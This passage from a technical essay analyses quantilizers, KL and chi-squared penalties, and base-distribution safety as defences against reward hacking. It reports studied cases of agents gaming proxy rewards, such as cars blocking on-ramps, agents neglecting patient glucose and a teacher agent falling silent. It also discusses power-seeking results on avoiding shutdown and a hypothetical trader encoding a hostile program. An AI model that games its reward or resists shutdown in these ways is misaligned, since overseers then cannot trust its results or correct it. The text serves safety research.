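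For example, suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³ under γ. A policy could raise the chance of a score above a million to 1 in 100,000 and leave everything else almost unchanged. That adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 10. Very high scores are so improbable under a light-tailed γ that producing them even occasionally incurs a large KL penalty.

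A quantilizer can't do that, because it can't multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q. Its bound holds whenever the average cost is finite, which is possible even with a heavy-tailed cost. But a quantilizer can be safe from the worst outcome without being useful. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's expected true value tends to the average under γ as the threshold rises, because the options with extreme scores are mostly ordinary ones with extreme errors.

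When the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected true value without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give an example where independence fails even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. True value follows a bell curve, and only options near the middle have any error. The highest scores then come from mediocre options with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores eventually yields an average true value of zero.

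To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two reward models used to train language models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores of the written texts roughly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail, while the larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for the highest-scoring text they could find. A policy that produced their best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model. Its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, and a developer could easily find a better use for that much divergence.

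This is decent evidence that those two models don't have the problem. It is weaker evidence about others, since both are small by current standards and no search can cover all of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. The researchers also measured the tail of the score, not of the error, which nobody could observe. The problem is more likely for the stock trader, because financial returns are known to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping such an agent's reward would remove any incentive to consider huge gains or losses. Their theorem proves that bad policies exist and score well, but many other policies score well too, so it leaves open whether training would find a bad one.

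### Penalties based on correlation

Another way to limit hidden costs is to limit how much they vary under γ. This leads to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_\gamma\!\left[\left(\frac{p(a)}{\gamma(a)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

If the hidden cost has standard deviation σ under γ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (a standard limit on how strongly two quantities can vary together) gives

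$$\mathbb{E}_p[c] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\gamma[c] + \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(p\,\|\,\gamma)}.$$

For a quantilizer whose cut-off splits no action, χ² is 1/q − 1, or 9 at q = 0.1. With an average hidden cost of zero and σ = 1, the best policy for the four actions drops A and has density ratios of about 9, 18 and 25 for B, C and D, whereas a quantilizer would give all three the same ratio. Once σ exceeds 1.33, the standard deviation of the scores, imitation has the best guarantee. A cost of 100 on D alone has a standard deviation of 3.16, so a designer who wants a guarantee against every cost that varies this much has to imitate.

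The table shows how the best policy for the same four actions depends on what the designer assumes. The guaranteed values cannot be used to rank the policies, because each is the worst case over a different set of allowed costs.

| Hidden costs allowed | Limit on D's hidden cost | Best policy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative, average at most 0.1 | 100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 4.32 |
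| Signed average at most 0.1, benefits up to 1 | 1,099 | Imitation | 1.33 |
| Signed average at most 0.1, costs up to 5 | 5 | Maximizer | 5.00 |
| Signed average at most 0.1, no other limit | None | Imitation | 1.33 |
| KL set, 1/β = 3.56 | 24.6 | KL penalty | 1.80 |
| Average zero, standard deviation at most 1 | 31.6 | Ratios rising with score | 2.47 |

Designers rarely know the standard deviation of a cost they can't see. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from something they may have a better idea of, the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward on behaviour drawn from the reference policy. Their reasoning is that people choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary conditions. In traffic, for instance, average speed tracks commuting time fairly well as long as people drive normally. Their theorem is

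$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where both gains are improvements over the reference policy, in standard deviations. As with Taylor's bound, it requires that the agent never does anything the reference policy wouldn't.

In the four-action example, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a proxy gain of 2.92 standard deviations. If r = 0.8, the divergence penalty is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the true gain is at least (2.92 − 1.8)/0.8 = 1.40.

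This is a lower bound, though, and not the exact worst case. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* solves for the worst reward among all those with correlation r. The exact worst case, in the same units, is

$$r \times \text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\text{proxy gain})^2}.$$

Part of the agent's divergence from the reference policy raises the proxy, and the correlation determines how much that part is worth. The opponent can use only the rest against the agent. For the same quantilizer, the exact answer is 1.92, well above 1.40. The two formulas always give the same result on whether a policy with a positive proxy gain is certain to beat the reference policy. This quantilizer is certain to beat it whenever r is above about 0.23. The formulas give different sizes for the improvement, so they can rank policies differently.

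Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared and KL penalties on five tasks. They compared penalties on the agent's choice of action in each situation with penalties on how often it reaches each situation and what it does there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. An agent could give slightly less insulin at each step, staying close to the reference policy's actions, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits increases with this drift. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method (higher is better).

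| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

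Training without a penalty always did far worse than the reference policy. In traffic, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. Penalties on visits did better than penalties on actions wherever the two differed. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. Chi-squared made a large difference only for the robot watering tomatoes. On the language model, the gap of 0.13 between the two is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. When Laidlaw and colleagues measured only which situations the agent visited, ignoring its actions, KL had the better median on the pandemic task, −10.24 against −10.68.

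*Robust Optimization* trained agents on the same five tasks against the exact worst case. As expected, since that was the training target, they had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The paper also ran a more independent test, drawing 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels for traffic and pandemic policy. The new agents had higher average reward and less variation across a wide range of levels. One version of the method also assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the worst case was limited to those features, but did less well when the true reward included features that weren't used in training.

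The tests had two weaknesses. First, some agents reached situations that the reference policy never visits, where the true worst case has no limit. The researchers excluded those trajectories and reported the frequency of unseen situations separately, so the published worst cases are milder than the real ones. Second, nobody had a principled way to set r. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best *true* reward, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't do. The later study searched over values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

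### Every convex penalty has an opponent

So many penalties turn out to have an imaginary opponent that it starts to look suspicious. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that every convex penalty has one. A convex penalty Ω is one whose graph curves upwards, like a bowl, and such a surface is the upper edge of all the flat planes that lie below it. Each plane corresponds to a list of reward reductions d, together with a fixed price Ω\*(d) that the opponent pays for using them:

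$$\Omega(p) = \max_d \left\{ \mathbb{E}_p[d(a)] - \Omega^*(d) \right\}.$$

Subtracting the penalty from the agent's average score is therefore the same as letting an opponent pick the d with the largest damage minus the deduction for that d. The argument doesn't require the penalty to be sensible.

A developer could, for example, penalize divergence from a reference policy that takes D 99.9% of the time. If D is the trade that crashes the market, this penalty pushes the agent towards the crash. The penalty still corresponds to an opponent who changes the reward, and the agent is still robust to every change in a precisely defined set. The theorem of Husain and colleagues even covers agents with no reward function, such as one that only tries to match an expert's behaviour. If good and bad penalties both have a worst-case reading, having one is no evidence that a penalty is good.

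Two further results make this reading less impressive. Husain and colleagues prove that the penalized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. But in the four-action example, the KL opponent makes every action worth 1.80, so every policy is optimal against that reward, including the one that always takes D. The KL-penalized policy is special only because of its guarantee over the whole set of allowed rewards. The same policy can also have different worst-case opponents. A bonus for randomness leads to the same policy as a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, since the two objectives differ by a constant. Yet Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst-case opponent for the bonus never lowers a reward, while the one for the KL penalty lowers some and raises others. An earlier analysis based on the bonus had concluded that stronger regularization might make an agent less robust,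 and using the KL penalty instead reverses that conclusion.

In their favour, these derivations turn a setting into a claim about the world. Once the developer knows the KL set, a penalty strength of 1/β = 3.56 means that no hidden cost on a one-in-a-thousand action exceeds 24.6, and someone who knows the domain can say whether that is plausible. The derivation for the chi-squared penalty likewise shows that the developer should ask about correlation, and the one for quantilization shows that they should ask about average cost. For a trader that might cause a crash, a limit on average cost is easier to defend than a limit on the average of an exponential, which is a reason to prefer quantilization that does not depend on duality.

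But the checking is harder than the derivation. Laidlaw and colleagues could measure r because their simulators contained the true reward, or a larger reward model that stood in for it. Kwa and colleagues had no true reward, so they had to infer the tail of the error from the tail of the score.

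## Why the base distribution has to be safe

Only the budget k limits Taylor's opponent, and the theorem takes k as given. The theorem holds whether γ copies a careful trader or a reckless one, for whom k is large. The safety of the whole scheme therefore depends on whether k is in fact small for the chosen γ.

### Rare actions and dangerous actions

Under a budget of k, the hidden cost of a single action can be as high as k/γ(a), and it has no limit if γ never produces the action. The rarer an action is, the worse it might be, whatever else the designer knows about it. Suppose γ describes a human trader who nearly always buys shares in round numbers, so that "buy 137 shares" has a base probability of one in a million and "buy 100 shares" has a base probability of 0.1. A broker would consider the two purchases about equally harmless, but with k = 0.1, the opponent can give the first a hidden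 cost of 100,000 and the second a hidden cost of at most 1.

Leaving out such knowledge can make the guarantee much weaker. In the four-action example, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 4.32. If the designer learned that C has no hidden cost, always taking C would be the best policy and would guarantee 8. A designer who knows something like this should build it into the ambiguity set.

The limit k/γ(a) also depends on how finely the designer describes the actions. Suppose the agent can carry out D through either of two brokers, and the designer lists these as separate actions with base probabilities of 0.0005 each. The largest possible hidden cost of each is now 200, up from 100 for D, although nothing in the world has changed. The quantilizer's worst expected loss is still 1, because it takes each version half as often as it took D. A maximizer that always uses the same broker gets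 a worse guarantee, −190 instead of −90, because the action it takes is half as likely under γ as D was.

So k/γ(a) is a poor guide to how strongly a quantilizer must avoid an action. A plan made of 20 steps, each with ten equally likely options, has a base probability of 10⁻²⁰, and so does every other such plan, including all the safe ones. The guarantee depends on the ratio of the agent's probability of taking an action to that action's probability under γ. A quantilizer can draw plans that are each extremely rare under γ, as long as it spreads its choices over enough of them.

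Relabelling matters if the designer builds γ by listing actions and giving each the same probability. If the list is A, B, C and D, then D gets 1/4. If the designer lists D twice, once for each of two brokers, it gets 2/5 in total. For k to be meaningful, the probabilities have to come from something other than the list, such as a record of what people do.

Such a record is also the best reason to treat rare actions as possibly dangerous. In 3,000 draws from γ in the four-action example, A appears about 2,700 times and D about three times. If A were harmful, someone would probably have noticed, whereas three uses of D are little evidence that it is safe. Some actions are also rare *because* they are harmful. Experienced traders, for example, don't sell their whole portfolio in a minute. But other actions are rare because they are pointless or nobody has thought of them, and an action's probability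 under γ doesn't show which reason applies. Frequency is still a reasonable proxy for evidence of safety when the designer has nothing better.

### Estimating the budget

The obvious way to estimate k is to draw actions from γ and look at the results. If the chance of a harmful action is h, the chance that n draws are all harmless is (1 − h)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once h exceeds about 3/n. After 3,000 harmless draws, a designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in a thousand is harmful.

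This bounds how often harm occurs, while k bounds average cost. In the four-action example, 3,000 draws miss D about 5% of the time. If D has a hidden cost of 100 and the other actions have none, k is 0.1. If D has a hidden cost of 100,000, k is 100. A designer whose draws missed D would have the same clean record in both cases. A clean record can bound average cost only if severity is also limited. If no action can cost more than M, a clean record of n draws supports a budget of about 3M/n. When a reader of the researcher Adam Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* pointed out that the guarantee needs a limit on hidden cost, Jermyn agreed and doubted that useful limits exist.

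The difficulty goes away if the designer cares only about the probability of an event such as a crash, since M is then 1. But the designer may still need a very large number of draws. To keep the chance of a crash at or below 1 in 10,000 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the designer has to show that the base rate is at most one in a million, which takes about 3 million draws without a crash.

At that point the theorem does surprisingly little. Of those 3 million draws, about 30,000 fall in the top 1% by proxy utility, and they are a fair sample of what the quantilizer itself would do. A designer who looked only at those 30,000 would conclude that the quantilizer's chance of causing a crash is below 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. That is the same answer, without any theorem about worst cases. Testing γ has the advantage that the result covers every proxy utility at once, so the designer can change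 the agent's goal without starting again. The theorem is more valuable when the evidence about γ is older and broader than any test, as with a century of ordinary trading. (Even then, the costs must not change once the agent is running.)

If k is underestimated, the agent's expected loss can exceed the intended limit by the same factor. *Embedded Agency* suggests choosing an acceptable expected loss r and setting q to k/r. With k = 0.1 and r = 1, q is 0.1. If the true k is 1, the expected loss can reach 10, and the mistake would not show up in the quantilizer's proxy scores.

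### When ordinary actions have large effects

In 2015 Taylor raised the possibility that most ordinary actions are very good or very bad, because small events have large remote consequences, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent could predict which are which. People's actions would then have a high average cost and an equally high average benefit. A quantilizer might preserve most of the cost but not the benefit.

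Suppose that every trade under γ eventually does either 500 units of good or 500 units of harm, with equal probability. Imitating γ does no net harm on average, but Taylor's budget counts only the harm, so k is 250. In the four-action example, no policy has a positive guaranteed value once k exceeds 1.432, so an agent that followed the maxmin rule would stop trading altogether. If the designer overlooked these effects and built the quantilizer with q = 0.1, good and harm would still cancel on average as long as the effects were unrelated to profit. But if the most profitable tenth of trades all came from the harmful half, every action the agent took would do 500 units of harm.

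How worrying this is depends on what the agent can foresee. When nobody can tell a trade that leads to disaster from one that prevents it, each trade has an expected remote effect of about zero, and k stays small. An agent that picks trades by tomorrow's profit has no obvious way to favour the harmful ones. The worry is more serious if the agent can trace remote consequences and its score depends on some of them. It can then distinguish between actions that look identical to the people who vouched for γ, so the designer's figure for k describes averages over groups of actions, while the agent can choose individual actions within each group.

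### Learning the base distribution from people

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. The usual answer is human behavior. Nobody can write down the probability of everything a person might do, so the designer has to train a model to estimate those probabilities.

Jermyn considers a language model trained on human text. The designer prompts it with "You are a good person who wants to accomplish", followed by the task, and uses the model's answers as the base distribution γ. Jermyn points out that this might produce a plan from someone who wrongly believes they are good. Asking for an *extremely capable* good person gives better plans but also makes harmful ones more likely. For example, a brilliant biologist might invent something useful that also makes engineered pandemics easier. Drawing many answers and keeping the best increases both the power and the risk, and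 could select a plan from a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A reader replied that quantilizers were meant only to be safer than other kinds of agent, not to make generative models safer, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger problem than the filtering.

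A prompt can also raise the average hidden cost, by the same arithmetic as the 1/q bound. If only one text in a thousand fits the prompt, the average hidden cost of those texts can be a thousand times the average for all texts. Evidence that human writing is mostly harmless is therefore weak evidence that writing that fits a demanding prompt is harmless. Discarding dull answers can have the same effect. If 99% of the plans from γ do nothing and the designer reruns the agent until it produces one that does something, the average cost of the remaining plans can be 100 times the average for all plans from γ.

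Designers have a reason to go beyond imitating existing people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a model trained purely to imitate people shouldn't be expected to exceed their abilities. A model that predicts people can do better, because the designer can ask it what a more capable person who doesn't yet exist would write. But designers have no record of how safely such a person behaves.

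A learned model can do worse than the people it copies. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a person and an AI that can both solve Sudoku, but by different methods. An imitator that can't follow the person's method will usually fill in the grid wrongly. If it gets the puzzle right once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses it as the base distribution will get it right at most once in 10,000, even though the AI could solve the puzzle by its own method.

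A policy learned from a safe human can also be unsafe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compared several methods that learn from human demonstrations without being told which behaviour is costly. In one set of tests, the human demonstrator had a measured cost of 0.00, but the policies learned from the two smaller sets of demonstrations had average costs from about 22 to 66. More data didn't reliably help. One method, which trains a policy until a classifier struggles to tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's, had a cost of 44.8 with the smallest set and 47.0 with the next. The results varied a lot between runs, so the small increase means little, but both costs are clearly above zero. A designer who measured k on the human would have set it to zero, which under Taylor's theorem means maximizing over everything γ might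 do.

### Why a good imitator may still be a bad base

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why this gap is hard to close. They study agents penalized for their KL divergence from an imitator of a trusted person, which is roughly how developers train language models. They begin by showing that even if the agent is close to the imitator in KL divergence, and the imitator is close to the person, the agent may not be close to the person.

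Suppose the person never crashes the market, and the imitator does so with 1% probability. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only −ln(0.99), or about 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the person. Training encourages errors in this direction because it penalizes an imitator heavily for giving too little probability to what people do, and very lightly for giving a little to things they never do.

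In the same example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a proxy utility that ranks the crash first causes a crash every time. Its density ratio is 100 relative to the imitator but unbounded relative to the person. The 1/q bound still holds, but its k applies to the imitator, not the person.

More careful learning doesn't necessarily remove the stray probability. Cohen and colleagues consider an idealized imitator that starts with every computer program that could predict the person's actions, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates on the evidence. For any program that predicts the person well, a slightly longer one makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. Both programs fit the past equally well, so past data can't favour one over the other. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program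 keeps about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. Once the event occurs, an agent with a KL allowance of 20 bits can pursue maximum reward, however careful the person was.

More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the events still to come take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of these descriptions grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

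A quantilizer is better protected here because its limit applies to each action rather than to an average. If it chooses whole plans with q = 0.1, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million plan to at most 1 in 100,000. But even at its original probability, a plan with a hidden cost of a billion adds 1,000 to k, and that cost would not appear in any record of the person's behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real system. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. The agent's KL divergence from the base policy was limited to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said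 nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time, and because empty turns are short, more of them fit in the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once silence had become the pattern in the transcript, Mixtral itself was likely to continue it.

Ten nats correspond to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model. The researchers thought it implausible that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably further from human teachers than from Mixtral. They didn't measure this. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the untrained base model's over the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time, and over the 20-nat agent's about 89% of the time.

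The experiment shows an agent finding behaviour that used little of its allowance, measured against the imitator, but was probably very rare among the people the imitator learned from. The experiment is small, with three agents at each allowance after the researchers discarded one that had learned too little. The behaviour, a teacher staying silent, is also not dangerous, and the experiment doesn't show that the highest-reward behaviour is usually simple, which the theoretical argument needs.

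### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator as the base. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give a trade probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0.5%, the imitator gives it 0.5%. If any model gives the trade zero probability, so does the imitator. Where the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

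As long as the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. It repairs the quantilizer's guarantee as well. Write ν for the imitator's probabilities and τ for the person's. A quantilizer based on ν then satisfies

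$$p(a) \;\le\; \frac{\nu(a)}{q} \;\le\; \frac{\tau(a)}{q},$$

so its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the person's own. The k that matters is once again a fact about a human being, for whom there may be a long record. If ν adds up to less than q, the agent can't fill its quota and has to ask for help with the rest.

The idea builds on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which proves that an event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge has a bounded probability with the imitator in charge. The chance that the imitator asks for help also tends to zero over time. However, nobody knows how to build such an imitator at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues mention training several models and taking the lowest probability among them, but are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument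 that the models cover all the important possibilities. Several networks trained on the same data could easily miss the same ones.

### Base distributions that nobody chose for safety

One result seems at first to count against quantilization for any value of γ. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that many kinds of agent, including quantilizers, tend to choose outcomes that keep their options open. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Since survival leads to two outcomes and death to one, at least twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death. In an AI system, the corresponding behaviour might be preventing its own shutdown.

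For quantilizers, however, the proof assumes that γ is uniform over the available outcomes. Turner's shorter account, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, describes this as "a uniform prior over plans". Working through the six assignments shows how much depends on it:

| Base probability of death | q | Survival likelier | Equal | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
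| 1/3 (uniform) | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 (uniform) | 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/3 (uniform) | 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 98% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 98% | 0.01 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

With a uniform γ, even an agent that only imitates γ is more likely to survive than die under every assignment of utilities, so the tendency exists before any selection. If the designer wants to prevent survival, this γ has a high k and Taylor's theorem gives only a weak guarantee. When γ gives death a probability of 98% and each fruit 1%, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses death at least 96% of the time, whatever the utilities are. The tendency returns at q = 0.01, because the agent can then choose the same fruit every time, even though γ gives it a probability of only 1%.

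So Turner and Tadepalli's result is compatible with Taylor's, because it applies to a designer who has no trusted behaviour to copy and gives all plans equal probability instead. Their count also gives equal weight to every reshuffling of the utilities. Designers don't choose goals that way, so the count doesn't give the probability that a particular quantilizer will seek power. But if most of the available plans involve gaining power, a uniform γ will mostly produce such plans, even at q = 1.

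## How the guarantee weakens with stronger selection

Even when γ is safe, the guarantee weakens as the agent becomes more selective. If a fraction e of the actions drawn from γ are catastrophic, the 1/q bound limits a quantilizer's chance of catastrophe to e/q. If e is one in a million and q is 0.00001, the limit is 1 in 10. Once q is as small as e, the limit is at least 100%, so the bound no longer restricts the chance of catastrophe.

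A better proof wouldn't give a tighter bound, because the bound is reached when the catastrophic actions have the highest scores. In that case, the chance of catastrophe is exactly e/q until q falls to e, and 100% from then on. *Embedded Agency* compares the setting to a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose e is one in a million, and a designer lowers q tenfold at a time, running the agent 100 times at each setting. At q = 0.001, the chance of seeing any catastrophe in 100 runs is still only about 10%. After three more tenfold reductions, every run is a catastrophe, and the average proxy score has risen at each step.

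### What a useful result requires

The cap on density ratios limits good results as well as bad ones. If a fraction u of the plans drawn from γ would succeed, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most u/q. To succeed every time, it needs a q no larger than u, and the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is then at least e/u. So the guarantee is useful only if γ produces successes much more often than catastrophes. If one plan in a billion would cure a disease, catastrophic plans have to be far rarer than one in a billion, and nobody could confirm that by drawing plans from γ and checking them.

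*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the same point about a model that imitates good people. The model is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under γ. Jermyn adds that each halving of q doubles the number of draws but adds only one bit of selection, so a million draws provide about 20 bits. Jermyn suspects that developers would get more capability from a bigger model trained for longer.

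Sometimes no value of q improves on imitating γ, because high proxy utility comes only with high hidden cost. In the four-action example, suppose C and D each have a hidden cost of 100, so k = 1. Always taking B would have a true value of 5, but a quantilizer selects the actions with the highest proxy utility first, so it can't include B without also including C and D. Its true value is −91.8 at q = 0.01 and −4.68 at q = 0.1, and the best it can do is imitate γ, for a true value of 0.43. The theorem is still correct, since Taylor's formula recommends imitation when k = 1, but limiting selection can't make up for the designer's choice of a bad proxy.

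A further objection is that a quantilizer choosing among long, complicated plans is nearly a maximizer. If γ favours plans with short descriptions, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ gets a similar proxy score to an agent that takes the best plan it can describe in n bits, give or take a fixed number of bits. The agent's plan has a base probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a q that small always does at least as well. Conversely, a short program can generate a list of random plans from γ. If the list is a few times 1/q plans long, one of them will be in the top fraction q, and the agent can specify its position in about log₂(1/q) bits. With q at one in a million, the quantilizer therefore does about as well as a maximizer limited to 20-bit descriptions, which can stand for very long plans.

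This comparison is about proxy scores, so it doesn't contradict the limit on expected cost. The comparison also depends on γ. A record of what people do needn't favour plans just because they are easy to describe, so a harmful plan with a 20-bit description could be much rarer than one in a million. The objection is more serious for learned imitators, since the idealized imitator Cohen and colleagues studied gives extra weight to simple patterns.

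### Many small selections

When an agent quantilizes each step separately, its overall selection can be extreme even if its selection at each step is mild. If the density ratio at each of n steps can be as high as 1/q, the ratio for the whole sequence can reach (1/q)ⁿ. With q = 0.5 and 20 steps, that is 2²⁰, or about a million.

Taylor illustrated this in 2015 with two identical games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that many points, and γ picks numbers uniformly. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8 always names two numbers above 0.875. Under γ, both numbers are that high only one time in 64. If all the hidden cost lies in those pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times that of γ. An agent that instead picks from the top eighth of pairs, ranked by total score, draws uniformly from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Its expected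 cost is only 8 times that of γ, but its average score is lower, at 1.67 points rather than 1.88.

A designer can keep the overall ratio fixed by selecting less at each step, but over a long task this leaves very little selection. Suppose there are 1,000 such games and the designer wants an overall ratio of at most 100. An agent that treats every game alike can discard only the lowest 0.5% of numbers in each, and averages about 502 points, compared with 500 for imitation. An agent that chooses whole sequences from the top 1% averages about 524, and a maximizer would score 1,000.

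Repeated training can compound selection in the same way. A reader of Jermyn's post suggested feeding a model's outputs back into its training data, so that what it produces as fairly good biology research gradually improves. If each round keeps the top tenth of outputs and the model learns to imitate them perfectly, six rounds give the same distribution as selecting once with q at one in a million. Jermyn hoped that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but thought there could easily be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model. *Embedded Agency* raises the related worry that a quantilizer that builds other agents has no special reason to make them quantilizers.

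### Costs that add up

The million-fold ratio matters only if the harm can lie in a particular combination of steps. Suppose instead that each step has its own hidden cost cᵢ, that the total is the sum of these, and that a choice at one step doesn't affect what happens at the others. Applying the 1/q bound to each step and adding up the results gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_i c_i(a_i)\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_\gamma[c_i(a_i)].$$

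For 20 steps with q = 0.5, the agent's expected cost is now at most twice that of imitation. The total can still grow large in a long task because the cost of imitation adds up too. If each trade under γ has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, an agent with q = 0.01 has at most a 10% chance of causing one over 1,000 trades. Over 10,000 trades, the bound is 100%, while imitation would cause a crash about 1% of the time.

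In Taylor's example of how badly the assumption can fail, an agent decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and γ is a coin toss. Unknown to the agent's designers, another computer records a 1 for each sale and a 0 for each purchase, and after a million minutes runs the result as a program. If the trades encode a hostile AI, the computer will run it. Each trade has a base probability of 50%, so a designer who assumed that costs add up would think the agent at most twice as costly as γ. But any particular sequence of a million trades has a base probability of 2^(−1,000,000).

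An agent that ranks each trade by its own profit has no reason to write this program, as Taylor acknowledged. But more ordinary harms can also come from combinations of actions. With q = 0.5 and a coin toss for γ, the agent takes the higher-scoring option every minute, as a maximizer would. If it trades large blocks of shares and selling always scores higher, it will sell for hours, which could push the price down even if no single sale would.

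Taylor asked whether some assumption between these extremes would permit separate selection while still ruling out the hostile program. One candidate is a limit on how many steps can interact. If the total cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m steps, the same algebra shows that the agent's expected cost is at most (1/q)ᵐ times that of γ, however long the task is. With q = 0.5 and m = 5, that factor is 32. The designer would still need a reason to believe that no harm depends on a combination of more than five steps.

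### Planning over many steps

In most tasks, each choice changes the options at the next. *Quantilal control* is the version of quantilization described earlier for such tasks. Its penalty depends on the largest ratio of visiting frequencies, with later visits discounted by a fixed factor per step.

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that a computer can find an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An earlier result of Kosoy's gave only approximations, though to any desired accuracy. The exact policy depends only on the current situation, not on the history that led to it, but unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. Its guaranteed value is never below that of imitating the reference policy. If the reference policy also ignores history, this value approaches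 a limit as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, so a long task doesn't ruin the guarantee by itself.

These results assume that the designer can list the situations and knows how actions lead from one to another. The largest ratio between a policy's visiting frequency and the reference policy's also depends heavily on what counts as a situation. If an agent moves between two rooms for 20 steps, and the reference policy spends half its time in each, the ratio cannot exceed two. If the designer instead counts every history of 20 moves as a separate situation, the ratio can be about a million again.

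The same choice arises with the trading agent. If the description includes the other computer's file, each possible program is a separate situation, and the penalty would let the agent write the hostile one only very rarely. If the description includes only share prices, hidden costs no longer belong to the listed situations, and the guarantee fails, though nothing in the calculation shows it.

### How much selection is best when rewards are corrupt

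Everitt and colleagues worked out the best amount of selection for an agent that may observe false rewards. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in a fraction e of situations the observed reward may be wrong. The agent explores every situation, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, goes to it and stays. The proof assumes that the agent can reach and remain in any situation. It also assumes that high rewards are plentiful, in the sense that for any x between 0 and 1, at most a fraction x of situations have a true reward below x. For example, at most half have a true reward below 0.5.

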